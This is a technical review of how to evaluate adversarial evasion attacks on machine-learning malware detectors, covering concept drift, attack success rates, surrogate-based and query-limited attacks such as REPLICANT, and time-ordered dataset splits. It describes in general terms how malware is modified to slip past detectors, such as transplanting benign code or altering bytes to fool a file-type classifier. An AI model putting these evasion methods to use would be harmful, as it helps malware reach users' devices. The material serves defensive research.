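# Evaluating adversarial attacks on malware detectors under concept drift and class imbalance

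## Malware detectors, evasion attacks and why one test set is not enough

Malware is software written to harm the people whose devices run it, for example by stealing data or sending paid text messages. App stores and antivirus companies receive more new programs than analysts can inspect by hand, so they use machine learning for part of the work. A machine-learning malware detector is a classifier trained on programs labeled malicious or benign. It scores each new program and flags the program as malicious when the score passes a threshold.

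An evasion attack modifies a malicious program to try to make an already trained detector classify it as benign, while keeping the program functional. Researchers measure a detector's resistance by attacking the malware in a test set and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), the share that evades detection. They usually use one test set and ignore when its programs appeared. But malware and benign software both change over time, so an ASR measured once may not hold a year later. The proportion of malware in a test set also often differs from the proportion in deployment.

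### How a static detector reaches a decision

Static analysis inspects a program's file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a controlled environment, such as an emulator, and records its behaviour. According to *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020), obfuscated code can make static analysis unreliable, while dynamic analysis takes more time and computing power and can miss malware that recognises a virtual environment.

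Drebin, a static Android malware detector that recurs throughout this literature, is a good example because its arithmetic is simple. An Android app is a zipped archive, and Drebin reads two files in it. The manifest lists, among other things, the permissions the app requests. The compiled code contains its API calls, which are calls to functions built into the operating system. Each item becomes a feature with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an app with a 0 for the permission SEND_SMS and a 1 for the API call getDeviceId. The full list can exceed two million features.

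Training assigns each feature a weight, positive if it points towards malware and negative if it points towards benign software. The score of an app with feature vector $x$ is

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant. Since every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, this is just the sum of the weights of the features present, plus $b$. Drebin flags the app if $f(x) \geq 0$.

Some features distinguish malware from benign apps far better than others. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the Drebin data, about 54% of malicious apps request SEND_SMS, against 3% of benign ones. The INTERNET permission hardly helps, since 96% of malware and 83% of benign apps request it. Even an informative feature can mislead a detector. In one example from the paper, a linear classifier wrongly flagged a benign app, and SEND_SMS was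 the most influential feature in that decision.

The threshold need not be zero. A detector with a higher threshold wrongly flags fewer benign apps but misses more malware. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, most of whom worked at the antivirus company Avast, set the threshold to control the false alarm rate. They call this common practice in security, where false alarms can be extremely costly.

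### From counts to rates

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malware.

| | Flagged as malware | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of malware that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign programs that it wrongly flags: 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are in fact malware: 80 of 98, or about 82%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and true positive rate $R$,

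$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which comes to about 0.81 here. TPR and FPR each use a single row of the table. Precision combines both rows, and so it (and F1 with it) depends on how much malware the test set holds.

Now an attacker modifies the malware, and 60 of the 80 apps that the detector had caught evade it. The ASR is 60 of 80, or 75%. The denominator leaves out the 20 apps that the detector had already missed because, as Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, an attacker doesn't need to modify an app that already evades detection. A defender may care more about the detection rate under attack, which is the share of all malware that the detector still catches when attackers modify it. If the detector still misses those 20 apps, it catches 20 of 100, or 20%.

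### What the attacker changes, and what it can see

Pierazzi and colleagues define two kinds of evasion attack on a detector that computes a feature vector $x = \varphi(z)$ from a program $z$. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the feature vector such that the detector labels $x + \delta$ benign, without having to build a program with those features. In a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for a sequence of edits $T$ to the program such that the detector labels $\varphi(T(z))$ benign and the edited program $T(z)$ still does its malicious work.

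Turning a feature vector back into a program is hard. Different programs can share one vector, and some vectors match no program, so $\varphi$ has in general no inverse. Removing SEND_SMS only changes a 1 to a 0 in the vector, but it breaks an app that makes its money by sending text messages. Adding features is easier, but code copied from a benign app brings other features along with the wanted one. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. An attacker who aims for $x + \delta$ ends up at $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ represents the side-effect features. Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only where a feature-space attack does. The converse does not hold unless the attacker has edits that can produce any desired feature change.

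Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the detector. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, and can either try modifications and observe the results or train a surrogate model to stand in for the detector and attack that instead. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

The attacker's access to the detector and the kind of change the attacker makes vary independently. Pierazzi and colleagues edit real Android apps and assume perfect knowledge of the detector. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android apps from 2008 to 2020, alters only feature values, computing the changes on a simple surrogate model and testing them on seven other classifiers. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes an attack that modifies Android apps without access to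 the detector's internals and with at most twenty queries to it. There is no reason to expect an attack success rate from one of these settings to carry over to another.

### Concept drift

Most learning algorithms assume that the programs a detector meets come from the same joint distribution $P(x, y)$ of features $x$ and labels $y$ as its training data. Concept drift is change in that distribution over time. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, divide it into three components:

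- The features change, $P(x)$. Certain API calls become more or less frequent, for instance.
- The class proportions change, $P(y)$. Malware becomes a larger or smaller share of all apps.
- What the features imply about the label changes, $P(y \mid x)$. A new malware family might appear whose features look exactly like those of benign apps, so that a vector that used to mean "benign" no longer does.

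Some authors keep the term "concept drift" for $P(y \mid x)$ alone. Security researchers generally use it for all three, mainly because it is hard to tell how much of a detector's error comes from each. The SEND_SMS figures show why. If malware makes up 10% of apps, about 8.3% of all apps request the permission, and 65% of those are malware. If malware's share falls to 5% and each class requests the permission as often as before, 5.7% of apps request it, and only 47% of those are malware. The change in class proportions alone alters both how common the feature is and how strongly it indicates malware.

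Drift still affects newer detectors. *McNdroid* (2026) reports substantial degradation when detectors trained on apps from 2013 are tested on apps from later years, even when they combine static and dynamic features. Drift also varies by class and platform. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, found that the average confidence of two detectors was consistently lower for malware than for benign software in two Android datasets, which they take as a sign that malware drifts more. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, saw much less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps, though they caution that their PDF test may have been too short to show it.

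### Natural drift and deliberate change

Natural drift happens to a whole population of programs as Android gains new functions, developers change their habits, and malware families appear and die out. In an evasion attack, an attacker modifies one program to get it past a detector. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* separates the two by design. It uses dated apps as the source of drift, then perturbs the features of test apps to see whether an ageing detector has become easier to fool.

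Concept drift and evasion attacks overlap in real malware, because malware developers also update their programs to avoid detection. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) counts bug fixes and evasion techniques, including adversarial attacks, as ways a malware family evolves. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal, which runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines, and keep modifying the code until no engine detects it. A researcher who later collects such a program adds it to the dataset as ordinary new malware from that month, even though it is also the product of a successful evasion attack.

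Bošanský and colleagues call this feedback, in which the next period's malware depends on the current classifier, "adversarial concept drift". To test whether simulated attacks can anticipate it, they generated feature-space evasions, added them to the training data and compared the resulting detector with one that was only retrained at regular intervals. The evasions made the detector more robust to similar attacks but were not, in general, good predictors of future malware. Synthetic samples modelled on past changes in malware families did better, raising the true positive rate by up to 10% in some cases on Avast's own data. Malware authors do adapt to detectors, then, but apparently not in the ways these attacks simulate. The experiment did not cover problem-space attacks, which might predict future malware better.

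An ASR is hard to interpret when the effects of the attack and of drift are mixed. Pierazzi and colleagues deliberately split their apps at random, ignoring dates. They argue that with a split by date, they could not have told whether their attack succeeded because the classifier was weak or because malware had evolved in the meantime. They describe the relationship between adversarial change and drift as "still unknown". Counting only malware that the detector caught before the attack only partly separates the two effects, because drift can leave a malicious app detected but closer to the threshold, where a smaller edit is enough to evade detection. The low confidence that Alam and colleagues found on malware suggests that this happens.

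### Five things that a snapshot fixes

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the detector, the threshold, the set of malware, the attacker and the date. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each can affect it. In the first row, four malicious apps have scores of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 1.8, the threshold is 0, and the attacker's edits lower any score by 1.0. The detector catches all four apps before the attack and two afterwards. Each later row changes one of the five factors and keeps the other four fixed.

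| What changes | Detected before the attack | Evade after it | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Detector: another model scores the same apps 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Threshold: 1 instead of 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Malware: the test set lacks the two lowest-scoring apps | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Attacker: edits lower scores by 2.0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Date: a year later, similar apps score 0.6 lower | 3 | 2 | 67% |

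Researchers who report a single ASR have chosen a value for all five, whether or not they say so, and readers can't tell from one test set how the ASR would change with other values. The date is probably the easiest to overlook. For the same attack, *REPLICANT* reports a mean ASR of 70.0% on malware from the detectors' own training period and 78.7% on malware from the following year.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) describe adversarial machine learning as an "artificially induced worst-case concept drift scenario" in *TESSERACT*, a framework for testing malware detectors in date order that they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019. The description is useful, but an attack is at most the worst that one attacker can do with the edits available to it. The results of Bošanský and colleagues are also a reason not to treat an attack as a forecast of next year's malware.

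Pendlebury and colleagues also say that researchers should remove experimental bias, such as test sets with unrealistic dates or class ratios, before they judge defences against attacks. They found that such bias can hide a drop in performance of up to 50%. The bias distorts the ASR too, because a detector trained on close relatives of the test malware will catch apps that it would have missed in use. Those apps then enter the denominator of the ASR with higher scores than they would get in practice.

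## Specifying the attacker and the changes it may make

The attacker is one of the five factors that an attack success rate (ASR) depends on. To specify the attacker, an evaluator has to decide before running an attack what the attacker wants, how much of the detector they can see, how many tries they get, which changes to a program they may make, and how old their knowledge is.

### Goal, access and budget

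A taxonomy by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity and compromising privacy. Evasion violates integrity because it makes the system give a wrong answer that suits the attacker. The evaluator must also specify which part of the system the attacker aims to fool. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Gmail, where a file-type classifier called Magika helps send each attachment to a scanner that specialises in that type. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, they made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, so that it would go to an unsuitable scanner and they would not have to fool the right one. They showed evasion of the whole pipeline only as a proof of concept, so the share of malware that would reach an inbox could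 differ from 90%.

The goal also includes how far past the threshold the attack should go. Pierazzi and colleagues ran a low-confidence version of their attack, which stops as soon as the detector labels the app benign, and a high-confidence version, which continues until the score is well inside the range of scores for real benign apps. When a detector is in use, a slightly stricter threshold or a routine update may be enough to catch an app that barely evaded it.

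Black-box attackers who can submit programs to a detector may get back either a bare label or a confidence score. An attacker who sees the score can tell whether a change helped even while the detector still flags the program, but one who sees only the label learns nothing until the verdict flips. The terms "black-box" and "gray-box" don't make this difference clear. AdvDroidZero, a score-based attack on Android detectors, is gray-box according to *REPLICANT* but black-box according to *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026). It is safer to state exactly what the detector returns.

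White-box access is a strong assumption, and NIST gives the main reason for making it, which is to test a system against the worst case. Pierazzi and colleagues add that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. The assumption was true for Gmail, because Google had published Magika with the same parameters that it used in production.

The query budget can change the result as much as the choice of attack can. When Scano and colleagues ran AdvDroidZero against Drebin, 65% of apps evaded detection after 10 queries and 84% after 40. On a dataset with newer apps, the figures were 10% and 31%.

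The right limit on the changes themselves is less obvious. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually keep changes small because a person must still see the same picture. Nasr and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for malware, because whether a file is malicious depends on what it does rather than on human judgement. A file that still does harm after 1,000 of its bytes are changed is still malware. They still count changed bytes as a rough measure of difficulty and a way to compare defences. A size limit in a malware study therefore needs its own justification, such as the effort required of the attacker.

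*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) sets this kind of limit for an attack on Windows programs, allowing each program to grow by at most 5%. The table compares its attacker with four others.

| Study | What the attacker gets from the detector | Budget per program | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Everything, including weights | No query limit | Adding code from benign apps |
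| Scano and colleagues, black-box test | A score | 40 queries | Up to 300 additions or disguises of app components |
| *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* | A score | Six levels of 40 search steps | File growth of up to 5% |
| *REPLICANT*, black-box test | A label | 20 queries | Adding code from benign apps |
| *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* | Nothing; works on a surrogate | No queries | Up to nine static feature values |

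None of these columns records the date of the attacker's knowledge. A surrogate is trained on apps from a particular period, and a stolen copy of a detector may predate the detector's latest update. An evaluator should record the surrogate's training period separately from the detector's training period and from the date of the malware under attack.

### Four conditions for a usable program

An attacker needs a program that runs, does its harm and gets past whatever else the defender has in place. Pierazzi and colleagues turn this into four conditions that the designer of a problem-space attack should state in advance. For a program $z$ and a sequence of edits $T$, they are:

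- Available transformations. Every edit in $T$ comes from a set $\mathcal{T}$ of edits that the attacker can carry out automatically. The set might allow adding code but not removing it, for example.
- Preserved semantics. The edited program $T(z)$ behaves like $z$ on every test in a chosen suite $\Upsilon$. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same, so the definition is relative to the tests.
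- Plausibility. $T(z)$ passes a set of checks $\Pi$, usually manual, on whether an analyst would take it for a real program.
- Robustness to preprocessing. For every clean-up step $A$ in a set $\Lambda$ that the defender might apply first, such as deleting unused code, $A(T(z)) = T(z)$. In other words, the clean-up leaves the edits in place.

An attack can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack that only adds entries to an Android app's manifest. The app keeps working, but a defender could detect and remove the permissions that its code never uses. A limit on the number of changed features would not have exposed this weakness.

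Their own attack adds code from benign apps but never runs it, so the malicious part should behave as before. Using real code helps plausibility. Each addition may introduce at most one new permission, and not one that Android classes as dangerous. They installed and started the modified apps on an emulator, and reported an ASR of 100% against both Drebin and a hardened version of it. That figure excludes apps for which their code-transplanting software failed.

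Checking that a modified app starts is a weak test of whether it still works as the original did. Scano and colleagues retested several attacks by running the original and modified versions of each app on a phone for four minutes each, with the same automated interaction. They looked for crashes and checked whether the modified app still made the same calls to Android functions as the original.

| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without errors | Kept the original's calls |
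|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The first row covers attacks on Drebin. Against the hardened version of Drebin, the original code built no apps. For the repaired attack, the paper gives 32 in one place and 38 in another. Scano and colleagues created DroidBreaker, so they had an interest in the comparison, and their test is imperfect. They blame two of DroidBreaker's four failures on the monitoring tool and two on software that repackages apps. Still, an app that can't start can't do any harm, and the gap between the columns is too wide to attribute to the monitoring tool.

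AdvDroidZero's ASR against Drebin with 40 queries falls from 84% to an estimated 48% when Scano and colleagues discount broken apps. They multiplied the ASR by the average share of working apps and did not test each evading app. An evaluator would do better to count an evasion only when the same app also passes a behavioural test, and to say how demanding the test was.

### Comparing attacks on equal terms

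A new attack often combines a new set of permitted changes with a new way of choosing among them. If it beats an older attack, the reader can't tell which of the two caused the improvement. *REPLICANT*, published in August 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to separate their effects. It gives several attacks the same access and, with one exception, the same permitted changes, so a difference in ASR should come from how each attack chooses among them.

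The attacker adds code fragments taken from benign apps. The targets are seven Android detectors, including Drebin's linear classifier, neural networks and a detector trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The researchers trained each detector on three feature spaces, or ways of turning an app into numbers: Drebin with 10,000 features, APIGraph with 11,912 and RAMDA with 379. APIGraph groups Android functions that do similar things, and RAMDA keeps only permissions, API calls and intents (messages that Android components use to request actions from each other).

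The attacker trains a surrogate on different apps from the target's, prepares the attack on it, and then gets at most twenty queries to the target per app, each returning only "benign" or "malicious". The surrogate and target can each use any of seven classifiers, three feature spaces and two training years, which makes $7^2 \times 3^2 \times 2^2 = 1{,}764$ combinations. The researchers ran all of them with ten random seeds.

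The paper's own attack, also called REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning on the surrogate to learn a general policy for which change to make next and when to query. The earlier attacks work on one app at a time and follow the surrogate's scores. A baseline randomly chooses which permitted changes to make and when to query.

| Attack | ASR, surrogate of the same kind as the target | ASR, all combinations | Mean queries, all combinations |
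|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

The last row, a random baseline, is the most informative. An attacker who chooses among these changes at random and has twenty tries evades detection with 59.4% of the malware, about three quarters of the best attack's rate. Learning adds 19 percentage points to the baseline, the method of Pierazzi and colleagues adds 6, and AdvDroidZero's search adds 2, while EvadeDroid does slightly worse than random choice. Without this baseline, a reader would probably have credited AdvDroidZero's 61.5% to its search.

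The earlier attacks, AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid, are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they were designed to use the target's scores but were given only the surrogate's. The comparison is fair for an attacker who sees only labels, but it doesn't show how the attacks would rank if the target returned scores.

AdvDroidZero is also the only attack that did not use the shared set of changes. It performs poorly with a large set, so the researchers gave it a reduced set of 662 changes. They tested the effect of this reduction in a smaller trial on Drebin features. With the reduced set, AdvDroidZero reached 51.8% and REPLICANT 76.6%. With the full set, AdvDroidZero fell to 34.7% and REPLICANT rose to 95.5%. REPLICANT therefore leads when both attacks use the same set, but it gained 19 points from the larger set, about as much as learning gained over random choice in the main comparison.

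To compute these ASRs, the researchers worked out in advance how each code fragment alters an app's features, then applied those alterations to the feature vector instead of building every modified app. The results may therefore be inaccurate. When Scano and colleagues built apps with the repaired version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which also transplants code, an average of 20.7 Drebin features changed instead of the planned 5.0. Extra features could help or hurt the attacker, and some modified apps would break if built. The ranking of the attacks is probably more reliable than the percentages because all the attacks use the same kind of change, though an attack that makes more changes would presumably break more apps.

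### How closely a surrogate must match

Because the study varies one difference at a time, it also shows which parts of the attacker's knowledge matter. In the table, the adaptive attacker queries the target while applying the learned policy. The other attacker uses the same policy to evade the surrogate, then sends the resulting apps to the target without further changes.

| How the surrogate differs from the target | ASR, adaptive | ASR, finished apps |
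|---|---|---|
| Different training apps only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Different training year | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Different type of classifier | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Different feature space | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| All of these | 73.0% | 41.3% |

A surrogate from the wrong year cost the attacker nothing. The two years were 2021 and 2022, so this says little about a surrogate that is five years out of date, but a defender shouldn't count on a year-old copy of a detector being useless to an attacker. (The age of the malware relative to the detector did affect the ASR.)

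A different type of classifier mainly increased the mean number of queries, from 3.6 to 5.8. Each change still affects the features as the attacker expects. Only the boundary between benign and malicious has moved, and the attacker finds it by trial and error.

A difference in feature space between the surrogate and the target is harder to overcome. A policy trained on RAMDA's 379 features learns only changes that affect those features, which are a small part of what a Drebin-based detector uses. Likewise, many changes that affect Drebin's features don't affect the features a RAMDA-based detector uses. An attack that fails for this reason doesn't show that the detector is robust. When the surrogate also used RAMDA's features, REPLICANT evaded detection with 92.5% of the malware.

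The last column matters for anyone who evaluates a detector by crafting evasions on a surrogate and replaying them. Over all combinations, replaying gives an ASR of 43.3%, compared with 78.8% for the attacker who adapts. Both attacks use the same surrogates, policies and permitted changes, and differ only in their queries.

### When the attacker gains new changes

In adversarial training, a defender hardens a detector by attacking it, adding the successful evasions to the training data with the label "malicious", retraining, and repeating. *REPLICANT* tests how long this protection lasts if the attacker gains more changes to choose from. The researchers hardened detectors over 15 rounds using only half of the permitted changes. They then attacked the detectors with that same half, and repeated the attack five times, each time adding another 10% of the full set. They used white-box attacks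 so that a detector would not appear robust just because the attacker had limited knowledge of it. The experiment used only Drebin's features.

With the half that the detectors had trained on, the ASR was 8.7%. With the full set it was 91.3%.

The extra changes were more fragments of benign code, of the same kind as before. Adversarial training could handle the full set, since the same attack reached only 9.9% when the researchers hardened detectors with all of the changes. The detectors trained without the extra changes had learned to resist particular changes but much less about resisting code additions in general. A claim that a detector is robust therefore needs to name the changes the defender trained against, and the evaluator should hold some changes back from training and test the detector against an attacker who uses them.

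Testing a hardened detector only with the attack used to harden it is misleading. After 15 rounds of training against the method of Pierazzi and colleagues, random forest detectors (which combine the votes of many decision trees) missed 7.8% of malware under that attack but 77.4% under REPLICANT, an attack that could make the same changes.

### When a low success rate comes from a weak attack

A low ASR can mean that the detector is robust or that the attack is weak. The detector trained by reinforcement learning would look highly robust if it were tested only with the two weaker attacks. With a surrogate of the same kind, the random baseline evaded it with 16.8% of the malware and the method of Pierazzi and colleagues with 25.2%, but REPLICANT evaded it with 90.2%.

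An attack can also fail before it reaches the detector. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* contains a clear example. It compares two general-purpose attacks on apps from the KronoDroid dataset, both computed on its surrogate. FGSM takes a single step in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error, while SPSA estimates a direction by trying small random changes.

Both can produce impossible values, such as a fraction for a static feature that must be 0 or 1. The researchers therefore force each altered vector back to valid values, which is called projection. Suppose an attack moves nine features from 0 to 0.3. Rounding returns all nine to 0, so the detector receives the original app. The ASR is then zero for any detector, even one that a single real change would fool.

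This is what happened to SPSA on static features. The study measured the changes before and after projection, here for detectors trained on one year and tested on others:

| Source of the app data | Attack | Features changed before projection | After projection | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | FGSM | 9.00 | 4.33 | 22.2% |
| Emulator | SPSA | 9.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Real device | FGSM | 9.00 | 4.86 | 18.2% |
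| Real device | SPSA | 9.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The researchers conclude that SPSA's result of zero is not evidence of robustness, and they rely on FGSM instead. Without the two middle columns, the detectors would appear to resist SPSA completely and FGSM fairly well.

The check takes little computation, so any feature-space evaluation can include it. For each attacked program, the evaluator counts the features that differ from the original before and after projection, then reports both averages next to the ASR. If the average after projection is close to zero, the experiment has not tested the detector. The counts are better to report than the share of changes removed, which the study gives as zero for FGSM on static features even though the average count fell by about half.

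The ASR can be low even when the changes survive. On dynamic features, which count the requests an app makes to the operating system as it runs, about five of FGSM's changes per app survived, but the ASR was 0.3% or less. The detectors may be robust to such changes, the changes may have been too small, or the surrogate, a plain logistic regression, may have resembled the detectors too little for apps that evaded it to evade them too. To find out, an evaluator could check whether the detector's score moved at all, then try a stronger attack or one that queries the detector directly.

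According to the study, projection guarantees valid feature values but not a working app. Passing this check therefore does not show that a feature-space attack meets the four conditions of Pierazzi and colleagues. For attacks that build programs, the equivalent check is to extract the finished program's features and compare them with those the attack was meant to change.

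## Choosing the data and splitting it by time

After specifying the attacker, the evaluator chooses older programs to train the detector and newer ones to test it with and without the attack. For Android, a common source is AndroZoo, a research archive of more than 25 million apps from Google Play and other markets. It gives dates for its apps and, for many, the number of antivirus engines on VirusTotal that flagged the file.

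### Training window, test window and slots

Kan and colleagues use three lengths to describe a split. The detector trains on apps from the training window $W$ and is tested on apps from the test window $S$, which comes after it. The evaluator divides $S$ into slots of length $\Delta$ and computes a separate result for each. In their study, $W$ is the year 2014, $S$ runs from 2015 to 2018, and $\Delta$ is one month. They make $S$ longer than $W$ to see how a detector performs over the long term, but the right lengths depend on what the evaluator wants to know.

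Short slots show more precisely when a detector began to fail, but each one needs enough apps. Kan and colleagues' dataset has more than 1,000 apps in most months but only 75 in December 2016, because AndroZoo collected fewer apps late that year. If 10% of those 75 apps are malware, detecting or missing a single malicious app changes the true positive rate (TPR) by about 13 percentage points.

An attack success rate (ASR) needs longer time slots than a TPR because it is calculated only on malware that the detector caught before the attack. Suppose a month has 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, and the detector's TPR has fallen to 40%. The ASR is then calculated on 40 apps, and a measured value of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%. With three-month slots, the interval narrows to about 41% to 59%.

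The training window also limits which apps the evaluator can use to choose features. *McNdroid* builds its list of static features from 2013 apps alone, and Kan and colleagues pick their 10,000 features using a detector trained on 2014 apps. If an evaluator picks features using the whole dataset, information from the test period reaches the detector even though no test app is in the training set.

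### What a detector learns from a badly ordered split

TESSERACT, the framework of Kan and colleagues, puts two constraints on dates. (A third concerns the share of malware in the test set.) Every app in the training set $Tr$ must be older than every app in the test set $Ts$:

$$\text{time}(s_i) < \text{time}(s_j) \quad \text{for all } s_i \in Tr,\ s_j \in Ts.$$

Malware families are the main reason to train only on apps that predate the test period. A family contains many variants of one program, and a detector trained on one variant will probably recognise the others. If the training set includes apps from the test period, the detector catches families that were still unknown at its supposed training date.

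The other constraint says that the malware and the benign apps in a test slot must share the same dates. For the slot that starts at time $t$,

$$t \leq \text{time}(s) < t + \Delta \quad \text{for every app } s \text{ in the slot, malicious or benign.}$$

If the malware in a dataset dates from 2014 and the benign apps from 2017, an API call that Android introduced in 2016 appears only in the benign apps, and a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones. Kan and colleagues want malware and benign apps to come from the same period in the training data too. A mismatch there does not bias the test itself, but it can make the detector sensitive to features unrelated to malice.

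They measured the effect of ignoring these rules, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The table gives F1 scores for Drebin and for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. Malware makes up 10% of every training and test set.

| How the apps are split | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
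| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the apps into ten parts without regard to date, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been tested. Drebin's F1 falls from 0.85 with this method to 0.47 with the time-ordered split. Drift may not account for the whole drop, since cross-validation also trains the detector on apps from all five years instead of one. But a detector in use can't train on future apps, so 0.47 is the better estimate of how well it would work for a defender. Cross-validation also hides a difference between the two detectors, which score within a point of each other in the top row and 11 points apart in the bottom row.

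Breaking a constraint can lower the score as well as inflate it. When the malware and benign apps come from different periods, Drebin scores 0.30, well below its time-ordered result. A shortcut such as "new API calls mean benign" helps only while the test set follows the same pattern, and hurts once the pattern changes. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct a result from badly split data.

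### Dating the attacker's materials

An attack evaluation involves more dated material than TESSERACT's constraints cover. The attacker may train a surrogate on a set of apps and borrow code from benign ones, and all of these must have existed on the date of the attack. If $a$ is that date and $M$ is the set of apps the attacker draws on, then

$$\text{time}(m) \leq a \quad \text{for all } m \in M.$$

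A natural choice for $a$ is the date of the malware under attack. If the malware dates from March 2016 and the detector was trained on apps from 2014, the attacker may use a surrogate trained on apps from 2015, since a real attacker would have had a year to collect them. The attacker may not use code from a benign app of 2018, because it could call functions that Android did not yet have or reflect habits that benign developers had not yet adopted. The defender has an earlier cutoff, since hardening this detector by adversarial training before release means building the evasions from malware and benign code available by the end of 2014.

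*REPLICANT* tests one such overlap. In one of its settings, the target detector learned from 2021 apps, the surrogate learned from 2022 apps, and the attacker modified 2022 malware, some of which was in the surrogate's training set. With Drebin's features, removing the shared apps lowered the ASR by less than 0.2 points, from 98.16% to 98.11% when the surrogate was the same type of classifier as the target and from 86.27% to 86.11% over all pairings.

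This check removes only the apps that appear in both sets. The surrogate was still trained on other 2022 apps, including some newer than the malware it was used to attack. This also seems to have mattered little, since surrogates from the two years did about equally well, but an evaluator can't assume the same when a surrogate from 2022 is used to attack malware from 2015.

Borrowed code is easy to misdate because researchers reuse each other's collections. *REPLICANT*, for example, takes its code fragments from earlier studies. Old fragments are a legitimate choice for recent malware, though perhaps a weak one, because an attacker today could borrow from current apps. The same collection might be too new for malware from 2014. The date to record is that of the app each fragment came from, not the year the collection was published.

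### Why two correctly ordered datasets disagree

A dataset can satisfy all of TESSERACT's constraints and still give misleading results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025; released under this new title in January 2026) compares APIGraph and Transcendent, two widely respected datasets that satisfy those constraints. Transcendent contains the 259,230 apps that Kan and colleagues used.

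The researchers trained five detectors on one year of apps, tested them on the next, and averaged the F1 score over the months of the test year. This average is called the area under time (AUT). They repeated this for each training year from 2014 to 2017. The table gives the means.

| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| MalScan, which uses graphs of function calls | 0.72 | 0.56 |
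| RAMDA, a neural network | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC, a neural network trained with family labels | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Every detector scores 16 to 20 points higher on APIGraph than on the other dataset, although the apps in both cover the same years. Drebin scores 16 points higher than MalScan on either dataset, but a reader who took MalScan's APIGraph score from one paper and Drebin's score on the other dataset from another would see 0.72 for both and conclude that they are equally good.

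Chow and colleagues computed the share of test malware whose family already appears in the 2014 training data. In the Transcendent dataset, new families steadily replace the old ones, while the APIGraph dataset shows no clear trend. Both datasets sample the same period, so the difference must come from how their makers chose the apps. Chow and colleagues examined five factors: timestamp type, training year, app market, labelling threshold and dataset size.

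**Timestamps.** A split by date is only as reliable as the dates, and an Android app has several:

- The creation date records when someone last modified the compiled code. Attackers can easily forge it, and Android's build tools have removed it by default since 2016.
- The publication date is the day the developer uploaded the app to a market such as Google Play.
- Third-party dates record when an archive such as AndroZoo downloaded the app, or when someone first submitted it to VirusTotal.

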